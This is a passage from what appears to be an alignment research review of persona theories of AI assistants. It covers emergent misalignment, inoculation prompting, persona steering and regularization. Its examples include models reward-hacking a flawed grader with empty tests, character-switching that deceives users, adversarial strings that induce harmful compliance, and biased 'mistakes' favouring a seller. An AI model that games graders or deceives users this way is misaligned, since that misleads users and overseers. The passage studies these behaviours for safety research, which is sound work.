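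Dubiński and colleagues found conditions that reduce the leak. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. If another model had written the training answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned replies to 21.6% of unrelated questions when the instruction was restored. If GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and related or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers didn't help Qwen3-32B. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, but training on the same answers without the reasoning also cut it, to 6.3%.

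These conditions may help explain why Anthropic reported much better results. Its researchers found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and reasoning. But they tested the models without the training instruction, so their figures don't rule out misalignment when a prompt contains a similar instruction.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find prompts that bring back misaligned behavior after inoculation. The team inoculated two Qwen2.5 models on five datasets of bad advice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation sentence restored. For many other prompts, the team compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its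 average state on the inoculated training examples. Prompts that produced states closer to this average tended to get more misaligned answers, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 for the two models. Similarity between the texts of the prompts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

A developer could use this measure to decide which prompts to test before releasing a model. Its usefulness depends little on the idea of character, though. When Kwon and colleagues inoculated models against writing in capitals, the internal measure predicted which prompts brought the capitals back just as well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92. Because the results are correlations, they don't establish that changing the internal state would stop the behavior from returning.

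### Pushing on a persona direction

If a bad character has its own direction inside the network, the obvious intervention is to suppress that direction. OpenAI tried this in steering experiments with GPT-4o, and it worked much better for models trained on insecure code than for those trained on bad legal information. OpenAI also brought the insecure-code model back to 0% misalignment by training it on only 120 examples of secure code. A persona account is a reason to try this retraining, but so is the ordinary expectation that good examples undo bad ones.

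Vetter and colleagues used the persona idea to choose what to steer. In each of four open models, they listed the internal features that changed most after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked about 30 whose descriptions seemed related to things like manipulation, sarcasm or refusal. Steering towards these features caused misalignment in about one case in five, while steering towards random features from the same lists almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, steering towards a feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

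Descriptions of character help researchers find features to steer, but they don't indicate how large the effect will be. The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning didn't predict the effect of steering it, and some of the features that were best at causing misalignment were poor at removing it. Strengthening harmless features could reduce misalignment just as well. In Gemma 2 trained on bad medical advice, boosting a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. These interventions did not make the models less likely to give incoherent answers.

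A developer could also get part of the benefit without looking for a villainous persona in the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty, with a direction taken from the original model, reduced the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

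Vetter and colleagues' search for web documents that activate the harmful features might also help developers choose which documents to remove from pre-training data. After fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from these documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers generated from random documents. The villainous content therefore contributes to misalignment, but the experiment does not show whether removing it before pre-training would help.

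Interventions during fine-tuning are a harder test, because there are several ways to suppress a direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Nadaf found a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, then removed them in two ways while the model learned from bad advice. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction throughout training.

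| What the researchers did during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the persona directions from the activations | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Removed the same directions from the updates to the model's parameters | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Steered the activations away from the persona direction | 24% | 51% |

"Suppress the bad persona" describes all three steps, yet one prevented misalignment, one had no effect and one doubled it. The doubling comes from one training run per condition, so it needs repeating. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that steering pushes the model past zero on the persona direction and that training then pushes back. Chen and colleagues had already used the same logic in the opposite direction, steering models towards a bad trait during training so that training would do less to produce it. Both points are about how training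 responds to steering, and they don't follow from the idea of a character.

Removing the directions from the activations also eliminated the model's narrow behaviour. The share of answers showing it fell from 90% to zero, although Nadaf had required in advance that it change by no more than five percentage points. This may not matter when the narrow behaviour is bad advice, but it would if the developer needed the model to learn something from the same data. Drake and Eberstadt credit the method to earlier work, in which removing directions during training cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

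Nadaf also looked for a case in which rival explanations have different practical implications. If a model treats bad data as evidence about its author, bad advice on four subjects should be more damaging than the same amount on one. If misalignment is only a by-product of parameter changes that happen to affect several behaviours, spreading the same amount of data across subjects should reduce it. Models trained on four subjects gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for one subject, but the difference could easily have been chance. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to prepared answers, favoured the first explanation when Nadaf counted only misaligned answers and the second when he also included aligned ones.

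### Stories about well-behaved AI

The persona idea suggested a pre-training method before it was tested. If models learn what an AI assistant is like from text, adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training data should produce a better-behaved assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tests this idea and credits essays by janus, nostalgebraist and others with inspiring the test.

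They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary text and another from text without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AIs behaved either well or badly when the stakes were high. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Only some of the scenarios matched the synthetic documents.

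| Pre-training data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had the predicted effect, which carried over to scenarios they hadn't covered and lasted through post-training. With a system prompt that specified a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary data.

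The results for the bad stories fit the prediction less well. These stories had little effect at first, perhaps because the ordinary model was already close to chance (50%). After identical post-training, the model trained on bad stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. A persona account can accommodate this, but a developer reasoning from PSM beforehand would probably have expected the opposite. That developer might also have focused on removing stories about evil AI, which helped much less than adding good ones.

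The persona idea also didn't predict the size of the effect, the best time to add the stories, or the side effects. Adding the stories only in about the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively. The models trained on good stories scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven ability tests. They were also no better protected against emergent misalignment. PSM could have explained either protection or the lack of it, because good stories should make a malicious Assistant less likely to begin with, but enough bad examples would still outweigh them.

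A simpler explanation leads to the same choice of documents. Models can learn facts from text and act on them later, so a model that reads thousands of stories in which AIs accept being shut down may just learn that AIs do this. It could then pick the right option without having acquired a generally better character. Tests that require the model to act over many steps might distinguish the two explanations, but Tice and colleagues' models are too small for such tests.

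### The Persona Hierarchy Model

OpenAI once rewarded a chatbot for using creature metaphors while it played a nerdy character, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why some habits spread like this while others stay in the context where a model learned them. It proposes that a shared default persona influences the model's behaviour in every context, beneath whatever local persona the system prompt calls for. On this account, training in a context close to the default changes the shared persona, so the new behaviour spreads, whereas training in a distant context mostly changes the local persona.

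To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising users' solutions, and cheating on programming tests. Each behaviour had 15 versions with different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The team measured how narrowly each behaviour had generalised by comparing its rate under the training prompt, $B_{\text{train}}$, with its average rate under other prompts, $\bar{B}_{\text{other}}$:

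$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \bar{B}_{\text{other}}$$

A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under the other prompts has a narrowness of 50 points. If it mentions them in 60% of answers under every prompt, its narrowness is zero.

The team measured the distance between personas before any of this training. For each system prompt, it ran 10,000 pieces of web text through the original model and averaged the internal state at the end of the input. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between that average and the average with no added system prompt, taken over a range of layers. The behaviour generalised more narrowly as the distance from the default increased. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, which corresponds to roughly half the variation for Qwen and a third for Llama.

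A developer who wants to contain a behaviour can therefore compare possible training prompts and choose a distant one. The measure can't predict how far a behaviour will spread, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it only for ranking prompts. Distance might explain why "You are a malicious, evil assistant" works well as an inoculation, since that character is presumably far from the default, but nobody seems to have derived the method this way.

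Correlation alone doesn't make distance a handle in Woodward's sense, so the team tried to change distance by training models in two stages. In one experiment, the team first trained a model to mention goblins with no added system prompt, which moved other personas closer to the default. When the team then taught the model to praise users under one of the other prompts, narrowness was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the first stage. The account had led the team to look for this side effect, which matters to companies that train their models in several stages.

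A more direct experiment first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under a chosen prompt as it would by default. The effects of later training under that prompt spread more widely in all nine cases. For a "playful mentor" prompt, the narrowness of cheating fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

The control results are less clear. Making the playful mentor respond like an amnesiac character roughly halved the mentor's distance and reduced the narrowness of cheating to 10.3 points, as expected under the account. But when the team made an unrelated character respond like the amnesiac, the mentor's distance barely changed, yet the narrowness of praise still fell from 26.0 to 16.9. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from extra training of any kind.

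The team next used the account to design a method, which it calls persona-preserving regularization. The idea is to let the model change under the training prompt while holding its default behaviour in place. During training, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $f_0$. At intervals, the model in training, $f_\theta$, also answers some prompts with no added system prompt. At each token, the method compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token $w$, and adds a penalty for the difference:

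$$D_{\text{KL}}(f_\theta \,\|\, f_0) = \sum_w f_\theta(w) \log \frac{f_\theta(w)}{f_0(w)}$$

If the two models agree, the penalty is zero. Suppose the original model would begin a trick 0.1% of the time, and the model in training now does so 50% of the time. If we treat this as a choice between two options, the penalty is about 2.8. If the trick had risen only to 0.2%, the penalty would be about 0.0004. The method therefore heavily penalizes habits that the default persona almost never had, and nobody has to identify them in advance.

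The team tried this in reinforcement learning on programming problems. The flawed grader let the model write its own test and gave full marks if the test ran without an error, so a model could earn full marks with an empty test and a wrong solution. The team trained the models under a system prompt for a programmer, with the penalty weighted by 0.05, and then tested them under four prompts, one of which forbade cheating.

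| Training method | Correct solutions, average over four prompts | Cheating, range over four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| With a standard penalty for changing behaviour during training | 40.3% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The new method almost eliminated cheating and kept the improvement in correct solutions. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the improvement is less certain than the drop in cheating. Inoculation did badly here, even though the models learned from their own answers, so Anthropic's success with it evidently doesn't extend to every kind of reinforcement learning.

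This is probably the best example of guidance from a persona account, because the account led to the method, including the choice of where to apply the penalty. The account predicted that holding the default persona in place would confine a behaviour to the training prompt. This happened when the team taught Qwen to cheat by example. A version of the penalty reduced cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, while cheating under the training prompt rose slightly. In reinforcement learning, however, cheating disappeared under the training prompt as well, contrary to the prediction.

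Zhao and colleagues suggest after the fact that a model has to find a trick by chance before a grader can reward it, and that the penalty makes finding it less likely. The same reasoning applies to any penalty that discourages unusual answers early in training, which would explain why the standard penalty also stopped the cheating. The persona account's own contribution would then be the better accuracy, because the model stays free to improve under the programmer prompt.

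A broader rival explanation is that networks apply what they learn to other inputs they represent similarly. Zhao and colleagues' persona vectors are average internal states under different prompts, and mentioning goblins is hardly a value, so their results may be explainable without characters. The two explanations differ on whether the default persona is special. Researchers could apply the same penalty under an unrelated prompt, such as one telling the model to play a pirate, and adjust its weight until it restrained the model as much as the original penalty did. If cheating still disappeared and accuracy still improved, the method's success wouldn't be due to protecting the default persona.

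## Saying where a theory holds

A theory's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which its proponents claim it works. Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* uses the example of Newtonian mechanics, which fails for a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light. Soares lists the few signs that it would fail: light seemed to travel at the same speed in every direction all year round, light bent near the sun during eclipses, and Mercury's orbit drifted slightly. Astronomers measured the bending only after Einstein had predicted it, so they had even less warning than this list suggests.

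Physicists can now state the limits of Newton's theory exactly. An object of mass $m$ and speed $v$ has momentum $\gamma m v$, where $c$ is the speed of light and

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Newton's formula for momentum leaves out $\gamma$. For a satellite moving at 8 kilometres per second, the error is less than one part in a billion. At half the speed of light, the true momentum is 15% higher than Newton's figure. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 1% can therefore use Newton's formula up to about 14% of the speed of light.

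That limit comes from the theory that replaced Newton's, but a physicist in 1880 could have given a rougher limit. Astronomers had checked Newton's theory on planets, and the fastest planet, Mercury, moves at about 0.016% of the speed of light. Anyone planning to go a thousand times faster would have known that nobody had tested the theory at that speed. Saying only that the theory might be incomplete would have been just as true, but it wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to launch.

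Discussions of personas contain many such admissions. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical essay, calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves. Marks and colleagues, who defend it, are unsure how complete it is. The two sides could agree that the theory is incomplete without identifying which behaviour they expect it to get wrong.

### The limits PSM sets for itself

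Marks and colleagues list five things that PSM does not claim:

1. It doesn't claim that the Assistant explains everything an AI assistant does.
2. It doesn't rule out new abilities. No character in the pre-training text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so Claude learns that in post-training.
3. It doesn't claim that the Assistant is the same in every context. If a user fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests, the model has overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys everything.
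4. It doesn't claim that the model always stays in character.
5. It doesn't claim that the model plays the character well.

Each of these is reasonable, but together they leave little that could count against PSM. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, discusses the objection that language models don't behave consistently enough for us to credit them with coherent beliefs and desires. A defender of PSM can attribute such inconsistency to the third item if the behaviour varies with context, the fourth if no assistant would behave that way, and the fifth if the behaviour is merely bizarre. These items would show where PSM stops holding only if they specified conditions, such as when a model will drop out of character.

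One such condition, which anyone can check but which turns out to be wrong, is that PSM applies to the Assistant's turn in a normally formatted conversation, and that we should expect something like a base model elsewhere. Some of the examples suggest this condition. Chatbots asked to repeat a word like "company" many times can eventually produce text that resembles their pre-training data. Claude Opus 4.5, given only a placeholder where a user's prompt should be, replied with many lines of Python, apparently because it took the conversation for part of a program. Claude Opus 4.6, asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, continued the request as if it were part of a programming notebook.

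### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

Exhaustiveness is how much of an AI assistant's behaviour its persona, the Assistant, explains. If the persona explained all of it, the AI would never surprise someone who understood the Assistant completely. Marks and colleagues care most about whether anything besides the Assistant pursues goals, and they describe a range of views.

On one extreme view, the network is a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. It has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, which it could take off in an unfamiliar situation. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation. All the goals belong to the simulated characters, and the network has no more purpose than the laws of physics do. Marks and colleagues also consider whether another human-like character might be playing the Assistant, or whether the model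 might be writing a story in which a helpful Assistant gradually becomes corrupt.

The router view, which is in between, is that post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. If developers train a model to keep users engaged, the mechanism could switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters cares about engagement. Every reply would still sound like some plausible character.

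Marks and colleagues illustrate how such a mechanism could deceive people. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads the user although neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never gets the question.

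Someone who had established that both characters were honest would wrongly conclude that the system was too. In the discussion of the PSM post, one commenter suggested checking whether an internal detector trained on a lying Assistant would also detect this kind of switching. Another thought researchers could easily build a model that switches this way, because models readily learn to change persona on cue.

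The best-known evidence on exhaustiveness comes from a coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues. They wrote a user message saying that a coin would decide which of two tasks Claude should do. Claude would calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin landed heads, or write a program to poison a city's water as harmfully as possible if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

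The model was predicting the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences affect text outside the Assistant's turn. Every view can explain this. The network itself may have acquired the preferences, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or the model may have learned to tell stories that go the way the Assistant would like. One PSM author acknowledged in the discussion that there isn't yet great evidence about how exhaustive PSM is for current models.

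Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models with 400 versions of the message, balanced to cancel out any preference for the word "heads". Base models stayed close to even. The harmless outcome got 83% in the post-trained Qwen 2.5 14B and 79% in Gemma 3 27B, but only 54% in Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning on bad advice about finance or extreme sports, the same Llama model slightly favoured the harmful outcome, although the users in the fine-tuning data made only ordinary requests. The bias towards the harmless outcome was also larger for pairs in which the model, when asked directly, more strongly preferred the harmless task.

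These results connect the bias to the Assistant's character, but Nguyen concedes that they don't show whether the persona is leaking or the network has preferences of its own. They do suggest that the effect begins with training on pairs of better and worse chat replies. It appeared at that stage in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct but never appeared in OLMo 3 32B Think, whose developers instead used pairs of stronger and weaker reasoning. If more models follow this pattern, a persona account could specify which kind of training lets the Assistant's preferences spread beyond its turn.

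Another way to estimate exhaustiveness is to count the features that post-training adds to a network. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of the internal features were specific to the post-trained model. That study, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained a program to describe both networks with one shared list of features, giving each feature a separate direction in each network. A feature looks new if its direction in the base model shrinks to nothing. But an earlier version of the method could shrink that direction to nothing even when the base model had the concept, and most of the 3,176 features it labelled as new were not new. Minder and colleagues corrected this and found a set of features that really were specific to the chat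 model.

The 1% figure is weak evidence that the persona explains nearly everything. It comes from one middle layer of a small model, and it counts features without measuring how much they affect behaviour. Several of the new features concern refusals, false information and personal questions, which matter a lot to an assistant's values. Marks and colleagues add that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to find.

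A more direct approach is to vary the persona and measure how much behaviour changes. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites earlier work in which the story told around a task explained several times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona assigned to the model did. A persona assigned in a prompt is probably shallower than the trained Assistant, so this doesn't settle the question. But it does provide an estimate of how much the persona explains in one setting, which none of the three views provides.

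### When a bad performance is an excuse

Marks and colleagues defend the idea that odd mistakes are bad performances of the Assistant by comparing them to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. Or the number may have nothing to do with the character, for example because it is part of a coded message to readers. Only this last explanation would count against PSM. When a chatbot miscounts the r's in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues assume that the network lacks the correct answer, as in the second explanation.

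That assumption limits where the theory applies if researchers can establish separately that the network lacks the knowledge. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a suitable method, running several characters on an identical system and changing only the persona. Factual accuracy stayed the same across characters, while tone and humour differed sharply and completeness varied. If a model miscounts letters whether it plays the Assistant, a spelling teacher or a pirate, the network probably lacks the ability, but if only the Assistant miscounts them, the error needs another explanation under PSM.

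Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" just after its written reasoning had confirmed that 3 + 5 = 8, so ignorance can't explain the mistake. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network has conflicting beliefs about the Assistant. It may expect the Assistant to be knowledgeable but also to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. If so, the mistake should disappear when the user asks "What is 3 + 5?" and come back for other sums in yes-or-no form. Until someone tests this prediction, the explanation only defends PSM against a counterexample.

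The meaningless strings that make models comply with harmful requests are a harder case for PSM. Researchers find them by searching for text that makes a reply begin with something like "Sure, here's". PSM predicts that the Assistant will keep complying after such an opening, but it doesn't explain why the string produces the opening. Marks and colleagues attribute that to a bug in the network, like drunkenness making an author write a character badly. Commenters suggested instead that the string might somehow persuade the character, or that it might exploit an accidental overlap between concepts that never occur together in ordinary text.

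A developer could still turn this exception into a proper boundary by excluding any prompt to which the base model assigns a probability below a fixed limit. The exclusion would apply before anyone saw the reply. Without such a rule, the strange reply is the only sign that something went wrong in the performance, and defenders of PSM can dismiss any counterexample in the same way.

Researchers could also look for mistakes that serve a purpose. Suppose an assistant that buys supplies gets 20 sums wrong, and 19 of the errors favour the same seller. If careless errors were equally likely to favour that seller or not, the chance of at least 19 doing so would be $21/2^{20}$, or about 1 in 50,000, so carelessness wouldn't be a believable explanation.

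The discussion of PSM's main success also raised the question of what would count against it. A critic argued that PSM could have explained the absence of emergent misalignment just as easily, because so many programmers are careless. A PSM author replied that the training data look deliberate, and estimated that about a sixth of the answers add an unrequested command that gives everyone on the computer full access to a file. The author also said that a null result could not have supported PSM but would not have been strong evidence against it either, which means PSM would have survived both outcomes.

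It was at greater risk of being proved wrong in the experiment with archaic bird names. A model trained to use them also answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, including that the United States had 38 states. The critic admitted that the opposite result would have been much harder to explain away.

### Boundaries found by experiment

Researchers can also find a theory's limits by changing the conditions until the effect disappears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models of up to 32 billion parameters on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment increased as the model's error on the narrow data fell. Varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training made almost no further difference. Among runs on risky financial advice, the team looked for pairs in which the run that had learned the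 data better also behaved better. The largest difference in behavior within such a pair was about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions about harm. It was about 17 points on a standard set of only 24 questions, which suggests that small tests can be unreliable.

How well a model has learned the data is therefore a better condition for a domain statement than the learning-rate schedule. The test questions matter too, since the network's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful or misaligned its answers were afterwards. Scores on individual questions also correlated at about 0.3 with the pre-trained model's scores.

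A persona account would predict some resemblance to the pre-trained model, since the bad character comes from there. An explanation based on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier, would predict the same resemblance. If fine-tuning erases some of the safety training, the model may return to older habits without taking on a new character. Zhang and colleagues discuss this possibility but don't measure forgetting separately.

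They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each of a set of chemistry questions from a public website. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. A person who writes good chemistry answers doesn't seem malicious, so the persona explanation is most plausible for the extra misalignment from the downvoted answers. Something else probably causes the misalignment that both datasets produce.

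In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built this kind of comparison into a benchmark. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and for 12 of these they also trained a control on good answers to the same prompts. Training on the good answers hardly changed the models' behaviour. This seems to conflict with the chemistry result, but the data and the scoring were different.

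The benchmark measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and leaves out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. It divides each change by the most the score could have worsened, much as Liu did for improvements. It also tests general ability, because a model that has become less competent can look misaligned when it is only making mistakes. Domingues and colleagues flag any model that becomes more misaligned and whose ability score falls by more than five percentage points.

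Ministral-3-14B had the largest average increase in misalignment, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points of ability, so part of the increase may not reflect its character. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability but had an increase of only 0.217, so lost ability can't fully explain Ministral's increase. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but this may reflect a limit of the training method rather than an unusually robust Assistant, because most of the model's layers use a mechanism other than standard attention, which the fine-tuning method did not modify.

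Models with the same rate of misalignment can also behave differently. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. A persona account that predicts only "misalignment" could therefore get the rate right and still be wrong about the model's character.

### A domain statement that someone could check

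With these results, a persona account could state its domain in terms that other people can measure. One version would predict that fine-tuning an assistant on replies that suggest bad character raises at least four of the eight behaviours by 0.05 or more, compared with fine-tuning on good replies to the same prompts. The prediction would apply under five conditions:

1. At least 70% of raters who see the training prompts and replies, but not the results, judge the writer to be malicious or dishonest rather than careless.
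2. Fine-tuning changes the main components of every layer, and the model shows the narrow behaviour in at least 80% of its answers to new in-domain prompts.
3. The test covers the model's first reply in a normally formatted chat, with no system prompt and no text that the base model finds more improbable than a limit set beforehand.
4. Each behaviour has at least 100 out-of-domain questions.
5. The model loses no more than 5 points of ability, and its share of coherent replies falls by no more than 15 points.

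The account would make a prediction only under these conditions, and a smaller effect than predicted would count against it. The exact thresholds are illustrative, but the first condition is important because it would prevent anyone from deciding after the experiment that the insecure code had suggested a careless programmer.

The averages from Domingues and colleagues allow a rough check of the last condition and part of the second. They combine all 13 datasets, and the baseline is each model's original version instead of a control.

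| Model | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent replies (points) | Behaviours up by at least 0.05 | Within the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | −23.0 | 8 | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | −11.1 | 8 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −26.5 | 7 | No |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | −14.2 | 7 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | −16.7 | 6 | No |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | −12.9 | 8 | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | −0.9 | 2 | Yes |
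| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | No, because fine-tuning missed parts of most layers |

Three of the four models within the domain fit the prediction, but this gives the account little support because the thresholds were set after the results were known. The exception, Gemma-4-31B, is more informative. Its deception score rose by 0.425, but the only other behaviour to rise by at least 0.05 was hostility to humans, which is not what we would expect if fine-tuning had made its whole character worse. Excluding the newest models from the domain would be another excuse unless a defender of the account could identify what differs in Gemma 4's training and correctly predict which other models will share its resistance.

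## Extrapolating to capability levels nobody has tested

A persona account that is right about today's assistants could still be wrong about a more capable one. How far we can trust it depends on how the two differ. Suppose someone heats a kilogram of water and finds, from measurements at 20°C and 60°C, that every 4.2 kilojoules raises its temperature by one degree. They can correctly predict how much heat it takes to reach 40°C by interpolating, or 80°C by extrapolating. But the same trend implies that water in an open pan can reach 120°C, when it actually boils at 100°C and gets no hotter. They couldn't have learned this from the earlier measurements, because boiling is a different mechanism.

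Someone who understands boiling can predict water's boiling point from measurements at lower temperatures. A liquid boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the air. Water's vapour pressure is about 20 kilopascals at 60°C and 47 at 80°C, and its logarithm plotted against one divided by the absolute temperature is nearly a straight line. Extending that line to normal air pressure, 101 kilopascals, gives a boiling point within a degree of 100°C. Knowing the mechanism therefore tells us what else to measure, and lets us predict a change we have never seen.

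A persona account would similarly have to identify what could make a model's behaviour stop depending on its persona, and offer a way to measure how close current models are to that point.

### Scaling laws as a precedent

AI researchers already have one good example of extrapolation along a trend. As developers use more computing power, $C$, a language model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) falls along a smooth curve:

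$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b} + c$$

The constant $c$ is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes fitting such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. The constants came from experiments rather than from a theory of learning. Researchers trust these curves because they have held over many orders of magnitude for models trained in much the same way.

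Forecasts of particular abilities have been much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable trends in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. According to the GPT-4 report, larger models had been getting worse at judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 did very well at this task.

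Simple arithmetic explains some of these surprises. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time will complete the whole task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the task 60% of the time. The same applies to harmful tasks that take many steps, such as breaking into a computer network. A model's character could stay the same while the harm it does rises steeply, because it completes more of the harmful tasks it attempts. A persona account that forecasts only a model's dispositions would miss this increase.

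### Why a good character might not scale

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts PSM for the sake of argument but still expects personas to fail for superintelligence. The essay compares a base model to a betting market whose traders bet on the next word. During pre-training, the traders who predict human text well get rich. Post-training on helpful answers then moves money between traders who are already rich, such as from one who expects a grumpy reply to one who expects a friendly reply. This would explain why a few examples can produce a consistently helpful character.

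Pre-training text contains no real superintelligences, so pre-training can't have rewarded any part of a model for predicting one accurately. In the essay's example, Claude controls a robot that is making coffee, and a baby is in the way. A friendly character won't think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the plan if it did. A superintelligence would also face choices involving concepts that no human has had. The essay gives these concepts made-up names to show readers how little they know about what a kind person would prefer. How the model extended its character's values to these cases would depend on how developers trained it. People's values develop as they learn about the world, while developers mostly make models more capable by rewarding them for solving maths and programming problems. The essay predicts that these two processes will produce different values.

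The gap in the training text may matter less than the essay suggests. Models learned to play chatbots like Claude even though nobody had written about one before such chatbots existed. Marks and colleagues point out that text about each generation of AI enters the training data of the next, so a new model will usually have examples of AIs only somewhat weaker than itself. One commenter on the essay noted that people who made themselves far more intelligent wouldn't have an example to follow either. The argument may therefore count against nearly every route to superintelligence, not just those that rely on personas.

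Another argument is that as models become more capable, we should expect errors in their knowledge to shrink, while errors in their values could remain or grow. If training has given a model a wrong rule for leap years, its calendar programs will produce wrong dates, and a capable model will notice and correct the rule. If training has also made the model slightly too fond of flattering people, no program will crash as a result. The model may reflect on its flattery and decide to stop, but it will make that decision with the values it already has.

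A defender of personas could reply that some characters want to improve. An honest but slightly vain person might welcome criticism of their vanity. Researchers could test this by planting a small flaw in a model, letting the model choose over several rounds which of its own answers to train on, and measuring whether the flaw shrinks. If the flaw shrank more reliably in stronger models, that would be good evidence for the reply.

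### What reinforcement learning could build

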